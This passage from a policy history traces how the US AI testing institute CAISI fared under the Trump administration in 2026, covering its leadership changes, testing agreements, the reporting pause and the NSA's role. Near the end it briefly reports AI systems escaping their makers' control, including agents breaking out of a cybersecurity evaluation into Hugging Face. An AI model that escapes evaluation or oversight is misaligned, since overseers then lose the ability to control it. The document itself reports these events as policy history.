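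Burns lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official says the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Straight Arrow News attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had in effect blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

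Burns' appointment shows that Trump's officials had looked for a director in much the same place as Biden's had looked for a head of safety. They probably wanted someone who understood the newest models, and many such people have worked at these companies. It's less likely that they shared the safety community's fears. His removal shows how easily political leaders can block a recruit. Since the reported objection was to his former employer, it is weak evidence of how the White House would have treated a researcher with the same views who had worked elsewhere.

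His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such ties. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He had also led on national security in the White House science office and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July.

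Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, then also became acting head of the institute. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) describes him as a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had worked on atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics. Neither Fall nor Raman came from the safety community. Researchers below them could still have pursued that community's priorities, but ABC News reports that people left the institute, without saying how many.

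### What it worked on

The table compares the instructions under the two presidents with the institute's work in 2026.

| Subject | Under Biden | Lutnick's tasks | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | In the order and the 2024 memorandum | Included | Part of the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Biological and chemical weapons | In the order and the 2024 memorandum | Included | Company agreements that allow testing, few public results |
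| AI acting on its own | In the 2024 memorandum | Absent | Joint guidance on rogue AI agents |
| Bias and civil rights | Optional in the 2024 memorandum | Absent | No sign of any |
| Rival countries' AI | Outside NIST's main tasks | Included | Assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |

The institute's most visible new work was its assessments of Chinese models. In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable than American ones and easier to trick into obeying harmful requests. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the institute ranked that model by combining nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The ranking mostly measures which country is ahead. The cyber benchmarks also bear on catastrophic risk, but a model's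 mathematics score is little evidence of whether it could help attack a hospital.

This work won the institute support in Congress. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, credited the institute in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) with a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. The institute had once looked like a leftover from Biden's safety policy, but it could now present itself as part of the competition with China, which may have helped it survive.

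CAISI also expanded the testing agreements that Kelly had negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI as director. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). All three companies agreed to evaluations before and after release. The testing agreements are the clearest case of a practice that began under Biden and continued after both he and Kelly had left.

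Outsiders can see little of the institute's biological and chemical work. Its recent announcements on NIST's news page include no test for either danger, although one of the drafts there is about measuring how much AI helps people at a task. That may mean little, since an institute that found a model useful for making a nerve agent would have good reason not to publish the result.

Much of the rest is the kind of measurement NIST has always done, and an institute with no interest in catastrophe could have done it. It includes a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to making test results valid and reproducible. It also includes an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies adopt it.

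### After Mythos

The administration's attitude to testing changed within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026. Axios described the May agreements as part of a White House pivot "toward safety". On 2 June Trump signed the order that set up voluntary government access to new models before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focuses on cybersecurity standards, defending government networks and protecting American technology from foreign adversaries.

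Trump gave a central role in the new system to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government networks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model" and sets up the process for companies to submit them for review. The agency that had done this testing since 2024 would now work under a threshold set by the NSA.

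A week later, officials reportedly told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The pause arose from a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reported halt.

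The pause can't have been complete, because the institute assessed GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, whose weaknesses they were happy to publicise. By November, though, ABC News reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

Trump's own position on AI risk moved back and forth. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". The same month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. At the beginning of October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence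 Force"* (2026). Rishi Sunak had similarly met three of them before changing his own policy.

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the new body would coordinate federal work on AI and that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence". That order explains the institute's latest name. The institute's official task list still matches Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

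The institute's role in the new arrangement is unsettled. Critics of its informal reporting to the White House told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more influence and money.

Loss of control returned to the institute's published work that October, when it issued joint guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents. The guidance covers incidents during training and evaluation, such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face. Rogue agents were by then a demonstrable risk, so the institute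 could work on them without departing from Lutnick's list.

### The security agencies' own interests

The cyber and weapons work outlasted Biden, Kelly and the order, so something else must have helped to sustain it. The most obvious candidate is demand from the security agencies. Whoever is president, the NSA wants to know whether a model can find flaws in the software that American networks run on, and the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, wants to know whether a model can help someone build one. Officials at these agencies may want this work done without being influenced by effective altruism.

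These agencies had formal ties to the institute before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 the Biden administration set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute oversees. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the group's members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The group continued under Trump and is now responsible for evaluating unreleased models.

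This explanation fits well with which topics lasted. Cyberattacks and weapons each had a powerful agency that wanted the results, but bias had no such sponsor in the security establishment. AI acting on its own had no obvious sponsor in early 2025, and when the subject returned, the NSA was among the agencies issuing guidance. The NSA's own "Super Intelligence Security Center" worked on that guidance (NSA, 2026).

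However, the agencies answer to the president. Trump and Lutnick could have chosen the same subjects because of their own concerns about hacking and China, and an agency that agrees with the White House will look influential even if it isn't. The agencies' interests are also much older than the institutes. The NSA worried about cyberattacks for decades before NIST tested language models for hacking ability, so these interests better explain why the work continued than why it began in 2023.

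They also don't fully protect the institute. An agency that wants the test results can run the tests itself or take charge of the people who do, and the June order moved partway toward that. Catastrophic risk could remain a high priority for the American government while the institute that once led the work became a minor partner.

### The effect of better AI

A change of leader doesn't easily explain the administration's change of attitude in 2026, because Trump was president throughout. The AI systems had changed most. In 2025 Lutnick complained about limits on innovators. A year later, Straight Arrow News reports, his department cited national security when it made Anthropic stop foreigners from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government would have had little reason to do that if it thought talk of danger was marketing.

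Anthropic was also poorly placed to persuade Washington. The Pentagon had just blacklisted the company, and the White House reportedly refused to let a former Anthropic researcher lead testing. If the administration acted on the danger anyway, the evidence about the models probably mattered more than who presented it.

Public anxiety about AI was also growing in those months, ahead of the midterm elections, and AI companies had regular access to the president. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes an administration that was trying to reconcile its dislike of regulation with security risks it could no longer ignore, and was open to outside interests. The earlier quarrel with Anthropic may have contributed to the access ban, which the Brennan Center called chaotic.

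Improvements in AI are a much weaker explanation for the choices officials made in 2023. The agent that METR demonstrated at Bletchley that November could plan a scam but couldn't set up an email account. Officials who put self-copying and deception on a government agenda at that point were relying on a forecast from someone else.
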